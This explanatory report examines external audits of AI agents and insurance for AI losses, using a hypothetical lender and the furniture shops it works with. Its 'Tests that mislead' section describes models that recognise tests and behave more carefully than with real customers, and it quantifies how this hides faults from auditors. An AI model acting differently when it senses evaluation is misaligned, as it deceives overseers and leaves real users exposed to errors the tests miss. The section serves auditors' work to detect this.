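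METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by then it also had its own test results, and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field. (The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company might keep such a success to itself.) The claim was probably true, but Anthropic hadn't shown it. Anyone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the more useful finding that the company's reasoning on an important risk was poor and might fail on a model where the answer was less clear.

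The review belongs at AAL-1, probably towards the lower end. METR assessed a written argument about one kind of risk, and much of its inside information came from Anthropic's documents and answers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also used material from a previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report reviewed then, a draft of an internal critique, and replies to more than two dozen questions. METR went beyond reviewing documents by running its own tests of the model. But AAL-2 would have required months of work across the company, with auditors repeating Anthropic's internal tests and comparing its decisions with its policies.

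METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is a useful comparison. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had similar access. It saw the unredacted report and an internal critique, received written answers, and interviewed key employees.

METR published two versions of its 2026 review, one of the section as first received and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends that readers use the original version. This solves the problem of the silently repaired system, because the company can correct its report while everyone can still see what was wrong with it.

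For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR gives the exact assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, and any model finished after that is outside the assessment. METR also states that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

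### Who requires an audit

Most companies that use AI have no legal duty to commission an audit. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes demand to regulation, liability and market expectations, and concludes that demand is still too low given the value of the service. The furniture shops are an example of market expectations. Governments have begun to add some pressure on frontier developers.

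Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

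The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for missing a deadline, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

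The companies are to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due, so the contracts may not specify what the auditors should check against. The board committees may also meet before there are any audit findings to discuss.

The auditor's task is unclear. Under the September accord, the auditor was to assess whether the controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires. Her firm sells such assessments, but she is right. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a team for years or by buying three weeks of testing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already presents its pilot assessments as fulfilling its commitments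 under the accord, and he finds that claim plausible.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective from the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first US state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits achieve will depend partly on the criteria. Brundage and colleagues observed in January that existing laws generally require developers to have a safety policy but often specify little about how strict it must be. An auditor working from such a law can establish that a company followed its policy, but not that the policy is strict enough.

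The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for outside testing but not a full audit. Developers of the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators can do this without examining how the company makes its decisions. Developers can skip the outside tests if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Fortune reports that some people read the Act and the code more broadly, as implying a need for independent auditors.

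### Reading the report

None of these rules obliges the lender to hire an auditor, but suppose it does so to satisfy the furniture shops. When the report arrives, the shops should look for answers to six questions:

- What did the auditor examine? The shops need a conclusion about the agent and the people who run it, and a report on the foundation model alone won't provide one.
- What did the contract exclude, and why? An exclusion for lack of time is less worrying than one the lender insisted on.
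- Which version did the auditor test, and do customers still use it? The report should identify the model, the instructions and the tools.
- What did the auditor ask to see and not get? Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company.
- Which findings has the lender still not resolved, who is responsible for them, and by when? The report should also list the faults that the lender repaired before publication.
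- When does the conclusion expire? It should lapse on a fixed date, or sooner if the developer updates the model or the lender gives the agent a new tool.

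## How audits fail and how to tell

The furniture shops could get good answers to all these questions and still have a misleading report, because the answers all come from the auditor. The shops also need to know how often this auditor would notice that an agent is unsafe.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 lenders' agents, one per lender, and 200 of them are unsafe. A careful auditor and a lax auditor both pass 95% of the safe agents, but the careful auditor catches 70% of the unsafe ones and the lax auditor catches only 10%.

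| | No audit | Careful auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents accepted | 200 | 60 | 180 |
| Safe agents accepted | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe share of those accepted | 20% | 7% | 19% |

If an unsafe agent would cost the shops $500,000, the expected loss from accepting an agent is $100,000 without an audit. It falls to $37,000 after a pass from the careful auditor but only to $96,000 after a pass from the lax one, even though the two reports may look identical.

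A pass is also weaker evidence of safety when unsafe agents are common. If half of all agents were unsafe, 24% of those the careful auditor passed would be unsafe.

Nobody publishes what share of faults an auditor catches, but the shops can try to estimate it. They could have the lender plant ten faults in a copy of the agent, such as a missing approval step, and see how many the auditor finds. Ten is a small sample, so an auditor who finds seven might catch anywhere from 35% to 93% of such faults, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The share of agents an auditor passes is also a clue, and it is easier to obtain. In this example, the careful auditor passes 82% of all agents and the lax one 94%.

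### When the audited company picks the auditor

Most auditors depend on the companies they examine to hire them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how this affects auditors' reports, and what changes when someone else chooses and pays the auditors. They ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator.

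The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, assigned each of them an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers based pay on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for those whose readings came closest to the engineers'. The remaining plants kept hiring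 their own auditors, and near the end of the study the engineers repeated measurements at a sample of those plants too.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% fell in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

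A pass was therefore poor evidence of compliance. The engineers' figures imply that 44% of readings at these plants were over the limit, and that at least a third of the readings the auditors had passed were over it. Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, and the share of passed readings that were over the limit could have been as low as 8%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

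The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's use of penalties, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The regulator closed or threatened to close plants in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

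The pollution result is less secure than the honesty result, because a few very dirty plants account for much of the drop. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment also can't show which part of the package worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised when the bonuses started.

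Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions. Courts were already supervising pollution control, the regulator had helped to design the study, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system didn't work.

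### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, though they believe auditors in every third-party audit market have poor incentives to tell the truth. The conflict of interest clearly exists in AI. Whether the same remedy would work there depends on what the auditor is checking.

A second auditor can easily repeat some of the work on the lender's agent, such as counting account changes that lack human approval. If the first auditor found 2 missing approvals in a sample of 600 and the second finds 40 in the same files, someone has made a serious mistake or lied. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a frontier model poses a "very low" risk of catastrophe, so a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor could reward the first for guessing what the second will say.

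Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. An auditor of a frontier developer may need months to understand the company, and few people can do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. Their reform therefore fits lenders with similar agents better than it fits a handful of frontier developers.

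Auditors paid from a pool would still depend for access on the companies they audit. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides what Transluce's staff can see. An assessor who wants to be invited back may soften a criticism even if the company isn't paying for the audit.

Honest reports must also have consequences. The furniture shops can refuse to work with a lender that fails its audit, which would probably worry the lender more than a small fine. If a company can ignore the result of a voluntary audit, even an honest report may have little effect, as with a Gujarat plant slightly over the limit.

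The shops can look for some of the warning signs that appeared in Gujarat. One is a fee too low to cover the tests the auditor promised to run. Another is a cluster of results just above the pass mark. If the mark is 95% and an auditor's last twenty clients all scored between 95% and 96%, the shops should ask for the raw results. They should also ask whether the lender has recently changed auditors and, if so, speak to the previous one.

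### Laws that leave room to avoid the audit

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, and must publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

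For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Of two employers using the same software, one may therefore need an audit and the other may not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.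 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers published look good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. That employer may have stopped using the tool, so the removal doesn't prove that employers hide bad results. But they have a financial reason to, because a discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published figures could cost much more than the maximum fine, which at $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation.

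The city's enforcement did little to change this calculation. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

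The agency accepted most of the recommendations and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It now has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities. Both law firms sell advice to worried employers, so their predictions of tougher enforcement deserve some caution, but the Comptroller's figures don't depend on those predictions.

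A better law would require every employer that uses hiring software to say so in a public register. Employers claiming an exemption would also have to register and explain why they qualify. Auditors would have to register each audit before starting it, so that anyone could see which audits had begun but not produced a report. The furniture shops can include the same rule in their contract by asking the lender to list every AI system it uses with their customers and every audit it has commissioned, finished or not.

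### Reports with nothing behind them

A report that describes work nobody did is harder to notice than an employer's failure to publish an audit. In 2026 the start-up Delve faced accusations of producing such reports on a large scale. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. These reports cover data security, not the behaviour of AI, but an AI supplier may well offer one to a customer who asks for proof of safety.

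In December 2025, several hundred of Delve's customers received an email saying that their confidential audit reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet and were fraudulent. Staff at several of these companies then compared notes. *Delve*, written by an employee of one customer under the pseudonym deepdelver, alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, before any independent review, and that audit firms signed them. It also alleges that Delve's software offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, and published a page listing a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work.

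The best-known allegation is that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical. Auditors use templates and the standard prescribes much of the structure, so similar wording alone does not show that an audit failed. Identical descriptions of tests and results would be far more serious, because companies with different software and staff should have different weaknesses.

Delve denied everything when customers asked and blamed jealous competitors, as deepdelver acknowledges. The accusers are anonymous and give only one side, so their account remains a contested allegation. The writer does make it more believable by admitting that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it had no time to rewrite them. If that is true, some customers were partly responsible.

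Whether or not the accusations are true, they suggest some easy checks. The writer says that Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour security test. Even if everything else were free, that would be $30 an hour for skilled testers. The shops could calculate the hourly rate for the lender's audit in the same way. They could also ask the auditor for reports on two other clients, with the names removed, and compare the sections on tests and findings. And they could pick one test from the report and ask who ran it, on what day, and what the raw output was, which an auditor who did the work can answer in a few minutes.

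The remedy is to keep the company that prepares the evidence apart from the one that judges it. Software can collect logs for an auditor, but the auditor has to choose the tests and write the conclusion. The shops should be especially careful if the firm that sold the lender its compliance software also recommended the auditor.

### Tests that mislead

Even an honest, thorough auditor can be wrong about how the agent treats real customers, partly because some models can recognise a test. Invented customers tend to explain their problems too neatly, have implausible account histories and raise exactly the issues a tester would care about. A model that picks up on these signs may behave more carefully than it would with a real customer, even without any plan to deceive.

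Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of real conversations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and handles all of those correctly. Its error rate in tests is then 0.1%. Running 300 tests would have a 26% chance of revealing the fault, compared with 95% if the agent behaved the same way everywhere. Running 30,000 tests would reveal some errors, but the auditor would still put the error rate at a tenth of its real value.

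The clearest sign of this problem is a gap between results in tests and in real use. If reviewers find eight errors in 3,000 real conversations and none in 3,000 tests of similar difficulty, the chance of all eight occurring in real conversations would be about 1 in 256 if the true error rates were equal. Auditors who can read a model's chain of thought can also search it for remarks about being in a test, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down. Auditors can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, with the personal details changed, and running them through the same software that customers use.

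Narrow access has a similar effect. Suppose the auditor finds 70% of the faults in the parts of the system they can see, but half of all faults are elsewhere, such as in the connecting software. The auditor then catches 35% of all faults. In the example of 1,000 lenders, the auditor would pass 130 unsafe agents instead of 60, and 15% of the passed agents would be unsafe.

A finding can also be correct at the time of the audit and become wrong later. Suppose the developer updates the foundation model every month, and each update has a 2% chance of making a safe agent unsafe. If nobody repairs the faults, the share of unsafe agents among those the careful auditor passed rises from 7% to about 27% within a year. That is higher than the 20% of unaudited agents that were unsafe at the start. A certificate with twelve months left doesn't show this change, so the shops should compare its date and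 version number with the lender's record of updates.

### Repairing the market for audits

Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These rules cost little, and governments could introduce them quickly. But auditors in Gujarat already faced term limits and the threat of losing their licence, and they still falsely passed 29% of readings, so rules like these also need someone to check the auditors' work.

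Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One option is a payment pool. Suppose 50 lenders that want to work with shops each pay $60,000 into a common fund, for a total of $3 million. The fund could assign each lender an auditor for $50,000 and spend the remaining $500,000 on repeating ten of the audits, chosen at random. If an auditor faked five audits, there would be about a 69% chance that the fund repeated at least one of them.

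Whoever runs the fund needs to care about the truth. A trade association might want its members approved quickly, and an insurer that also certified its customers would have its own conflicts of interest. The extra checks cost money, although they may be worth it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

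The parts of the Gujarat reform depended on each other. A higher fee alone might just have paid auditors more for the same false reports. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat visits. An AI scheme that copied only the payment pool could therefore improve audits less than the Gujarat reform did.

Another remedy is a body that oversees the auditors. In 2002 the United States created one for the auditors of public companies, with powers to decide who may audit, investigate auditors' work and fine them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If such a body only read finished reports, it could miss problems, as happened in New York, where one review found one problem and a more careful review found seventeen. It should therefore repeat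 some of the tests itself.

Governments could also make auditors liable for what they carelessly miss. The lender's agent has a 1% chance each year of a $40 million fault. If a careful audit would catch 70% of such faults and a lax one only 10%, the lax audit adds $240,000 a year to the expected loss. An auditor who had to pay that loss in full would have a strong reason to be careful. But an audit firm with $2 million in assets and no insurance couldn't pay more than $2 million (it would be "judgment-proof" beyond that), so lax work would add just $12,000 a year to its own expected loss. If careful work costs $30,000 more, the threat of liability won't be enough to make the firm careful.

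Compulsory insurance for auditors would help victims get paid, but heavy liability might drive good auditors out of a market that already has too few. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. That seems a reasonable compromise once such practice exists, but for now a court would have few standards for judging an AI auditor's work.

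Repeat checks seem the best place to start, because overseers, courts and bonus schemes all depend on some way to tell a good audit from a bad one. The lender and the shops can arrange them without waiting for a new law. The shops can choose the auditor, the lender can pay the full fee in advance, and a second firm can repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the agent.

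## Finding out what insurance covers and how it is priced

Even a careful auditor passes some unsafe agents, so the lender still needs to know who would pay if its agent misread 5,000 contracts. It can start by checking its existing insurance. Some older policies may cover AI losses without mentioning AI, though the lender could lose that cover at the next renewal.

### Reading the older policies

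A lender of this size would probably have four kinds of liability cover. **General liability** insurance pays when the policyholder injures people, damages their property or harms them in certain other ways, such as defamation. **Professional liability** insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when mistakes in the policyholder's services cost someone money. **Cyber** insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems, and often pays the policyholder's own costs as well. **Directors' liability** insurance protects managers when someone sues them over their decisions.

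The lender can look for a policy that covers each event on its list of possible losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks older policies may cover a wide range of AI claims. For example, a directors' or cyber policy might pay if shareholders sue over exaggerated statements about AI, and a cyber or property policy might pay if an AI failure interrupts the business.

| Event | Policy to check first | What might prevent payment |
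|---|---|---|
| The agent promises terms the lender never offered | Professional liability | An AI exclusion, or a deductible above $8,000 |
| The agent shows one customer another's contract | Cyber | A definition of "breach" that requires an outside attacker |
| The agent falsely tells a landlord that a customer has defaulted | General liability | A generative AI exclusion |
| The foundation model is down for two days | Cyber or property | No cover for outages at a supplier |
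| A deepfake of the finance director obtains a payment | Crime | The lender never bought a crime policy |
| Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about the lender's AI | Directors' liability | An AI exclusion |

For the lender's agent, professional liability is the policy to read most carefully. General liability matters least, although it gets most of the attention in news about AI exclusions. A customer who loses $8,000 because of a false promise has suffered no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy wouldn't pay even without an AI exclusion.

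Definitions can be as important as exclusions. CSIS describes advice to security chiefs to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may refuse to pay for something an AI agent did on its own. The lender's agent changes addresses and payment dates all day, and it could get one wrong without anyone breaking in.

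The lender also has to check dates. A general liability policy usually covers injuries that happen while it is in force, however late the victim sues. Professional, cyber and directors' policies are mostly "claims-made", so the policy in force when the claim arrives pays. Suppose the agent makes a false promise in November, the lender's professional liability policy gains an AI exclusion when it renews in January, and the customer sues in March. Neither policy pays, because the old one has ended and the new one excludes the claim. Many claims-made policies let the policyholder prevent this by reporting the incident before renewal, so the lender should review its complaints in December for incidents to report.

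### The end of silent cover

An older policy that doesn't mention AI may cover AI losses because nothing in it excludes them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and then sold separate cyber policies.

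Silent cover is unreliable for the policyholder. Trout and colleagues call it a legal battle waiting to happen, because neither the insurer nor the policyholder knows what a court will decide. CSIS quotes the broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, found that companies are more interested in insuring against the risks of generative AI if they use it heavily or have already had a serious incident. But more than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies it surveyed believed that their existing insurance already covered these risks. Some of them may have been covered when they answered in early 2025 but have lost that cover since.

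In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives a description of the three main forms from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

| Form | Added to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
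| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products already sold and work already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, some privacy violations and copying someone else's work in an advertisement. If a hospital's chatbot gave advice that injured a patient, CG 40 47 could remove the cover, but CG 40 48 would not. The two forms have almost identical names, so a policyholder should check the form number.

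The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model, trained on data, with the "ability to create content or responses". This clearly includes the service agent. An insurer might argue that it also includes the credit model, because a score is a kind of response, although few people would call such a model generative AI. If the lender's professional liability insurer uses this definition, the lender should ask it to add that the definition does not include the scoring model.

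### How many policies have changed?

Insurers have quickly prepared to use these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. By the end of July, the company had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The two counts are compatible, because an insurer that files one form in forty states presumably produces forty records.

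Neither figure shows how many policies carry the exclusion. The title of a second article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), claims more than its evidence supports, because that evidence is the same count of filings. A filing gives an insurer the option to add the exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

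State regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. The lender therefore can't count on regulators to preserve its existing cover, and has to read every form that comes with a renewal.

The most dangerous exclusion for the lender is from the insurer W.R. Berkley, not ISO. Berkley wrote it for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. The exclusion, quoted in the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims that arise from any "actual or alleged" use of AI "by any person or entity". If an employee rejects a loan application by hand and the applicant sues, wrongly believing that an AI made the decision, the insurer could refuse the claim because of the allegation alone.

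Other insurers cover AI losses but cap them far below the policy's main limit, which a check for exclusions alone would miss. A lender with $25 million of professional liability cover and a $1 million cap on AI losses would collect $1 million if an AI fault cost it $40 million.

The Geneva Association adapted a table of 14 AI-related losses and eight types of policy from work that the broker Aon published in 2023. In 90 of the 112 combinations, the policy excludes the loss unless the customer buys a special extension. Most of these gaps probably just reflect how insurers divide losses among policies. A directors' policy, for example, isn't expected to cover bodily injury. CSIS also uses the table to illustrate insurers' withdrawal from AI risks, but Aon published its work well before the ISO exclusions existed.

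More exclusions are on the way. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, according to CSIS.

### What "arising out of" might mean

The ISO forms exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Suppose one of the furniture shops asks a chatbot to write the assembly instructions for a bookcase. The chatbot leaves out the bracket that fixes the bookcase to the wall. An employee reads the instructions, doesn't notice the omission, and has them printed. A customer overloads the top shelf, and the bookcase falls on a child. The parents sue the shop for $300,000, and the shop's general liability policy includes CG 40 47.

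The insurer would argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because it wouldn't have happened if the chatbot had mentioned the bracket. This argument doesn't require AI to be the main cause, and Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns builders that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

The shop would answer that the injury arose out of the customer's overloading and an employee's failure to check the instructions, and that it could have happened the same way if a person had written them. US courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, and read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. That helps the shop, but "arising out of" is a familiar phrase that courts often read broadly in insurance contracts, so the insurer probably has the better argument on these facts.

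The shop's position would be much stronger if the chatbot had only corrected the spelling. Rosanes writes that the exclusion depends on the connection to AI and not on how much of the work AI did. Read literally, that would exclude any product made with any help from AI. But the Trades Coverage researcher whom Rosanes quotes is narrower, saying that if a contractor uses AI for a single estimate, the exclusion could apply if the estimate *contributes* to a later claim. Correcting the spelling would not have contributed to the bookcase falling.

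Courts have not settled the question. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists the reach of the new exclusion among the issues that a lawsuit over Google's chatbot Gemini may raise. For now, the shop's best protection is to keep the chatbot's draft and a record of the employee's changes, so it can show which sentences came from AI, although in this case that evidence would help the insurer.

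The dispute also affects who pays the lawyers. A liability insurer usually has to defend its customer from the start of a lawsuit if there is any possibility of cover. The insurer may therefore have to pay for the defence at first if the parents' complaint doesn't mention the chatbot. If it does, the shop may have to pay for two sets of lawyers, one against the parents and one against its own insurer.

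Even without the exclusion, the shop might not be covered. General liability policies normally cover only accidents. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a recent dispute over whether insurers had to defend Meta, in which the court ruled that the alleged harm was not an accident because Meta had intended the design choices that led to it. The firm doubts that courts should treat software differently from other products, whose makers also choose their designs. The ruling did not concern an AI exclusion, but an insurer could make the same argument against a company that designs a chatbot to keep people talking, even if the policy never mentions AI.

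### Policies that name AI

If an insurer excludes AI losses from the older policies, the lender can try to buy affirmative cover, which names AI losses and sets out when the insurer pays. Insurers sell three types of affirmative cover.

With a **performance guarantee**, the insurer pays when an AI system does worse than an agreed standard. Munich Re has sold one called aiSure since 2018. Its experts examine the system, agree on a target error rate with the customer and base the price on that rate. The customer can collect without waiting for a lawsuit.

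This would suit the lender's credit model. Suppose the model predicted 400 defaults, 480 happened, and the policy paid $10,000 for every default above 440. The lender would collect $400,000, half of what the extra 80 defaults cost it. Recessions raise defaults even when the model is sound, so the insurer would probably want the contract to adjust for them. A guarantee for the service agent would be harder to write because the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

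An **AI liability policy** pays when the policyholder owes money to others because of its AI. Armilla AI sells one that covers legal costs and damages from hallucinations, inaccurate output and some regulatory violations, with a limit of up to $25 million. Armilla selects the customers, and two syndicates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, back the policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers coverage of up to $50 million. Barnes & Thornburg describes a policy for an AI company's agents that covers hallucinations, unauthorised actions and privacy problems. The policy depends on certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in quarterly tests.

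The lender most fears unauthorised actions by its agent, so this policy looks like the closest match. Cover still depends on a policy's wording. For example, a policy from the start-up Testudo, on sale since January 2026, pays when someone sues, so it might not repay refunds the lender gave its customers to keep them from suing.

The third type is an **add-on** to an older policy. In October 2024 the insurer AXA XL launched one for its cyber policies that covers deliberate contamination of training data, accidental use of data without permission, and violations of the EU's AI Act. CSIS says the add-on excludes companies that use other firms' services, such as ChatGPT, while the Geneva Association says only that it may not cover them. The lender built its agent on someone else's model, so it should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it would be covered. In June 2026 another insurer,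 CFC, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

| Type | Example | Pays when | What the lender should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance guarantee | Munich Re aiSure | The error rate exceeds the agreed one | Who measures the errors, and how |
| AI liability policy | Armilla, up to $25 million; AIUC, up to $50 million | The policyholder owes money because its AI failed | Faults in the foundation model; refunds before a lawsuit |
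| Add-on | AXA XL's cyber add-on | A listed AI loss occurs | Whether it covers a bought-in model |

A $50 million limit would be enough for the lender's $40 million fault, but price and availability are bigger obstacles. Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow in what they cover. Trout works for AIUC, so he has little reason to exaggerate the market's problems.

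Rosanes reports that no "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed in the customer's state, offers a replacement for the cover that the ISO forms remove. If an admitted insurer fails, a state fund generally pays at least part of its customers' claims. A small business that buys from a specialist outside this system usually gives up that protection. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

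Buyers also want to know whether these policies pay claims. Neither CSIS nor the Geneva Association mentions a paid claim in its survey of the products. Most of the products are new and insurers rarely publish individual claims, so the lack of reported payments doesn't mean that insurers refuse to pay. The lender can ask each insurer how many AI claims it has received, how many it has paid and how long payment took. An insurer with no claims yet should at least be willing to state in writing how it would treat three or four hypothetical claims, including one for the 5,000 misread contracts.

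### Is generative AI insurable?

Insurers judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it fails three, which the table marks in bold. CSIS classes five of the other six as under strain and one as met.

| Criterion | What the insurer wants | The lender's agent |
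|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Small errors do; one bad update can cause thousands |
| **Maximum possible loss** | A worst case it can afford | $40 million, and far more if many lenders share the fault |
| **Average loss** | A moderate, predictable amount | $8,000 for a small error, $40 million for the big fault |
| Frequency | Enough losses to learn from | 50 small errors a year, one big fault a century |
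| **Information asymmetry** | To know nearly as much as the customer | The lender has the logs and test results |
| Adequate premium | A price that covers costs and that customers will pay | Depends on a probability that nobody knows well |
| Acceptable limit | Enough cover to be worth buying | $10 million would cover a quarter of the big fault |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Honest mistakes, but not deliberate deception |
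| Legality | Clear law that permits the cover | Liability rules for AI are still changing |

(One list in the CSIS paper names frequency as a failed criterion in place of average loss, but its more detailed account agrees with the Geneva Association.)

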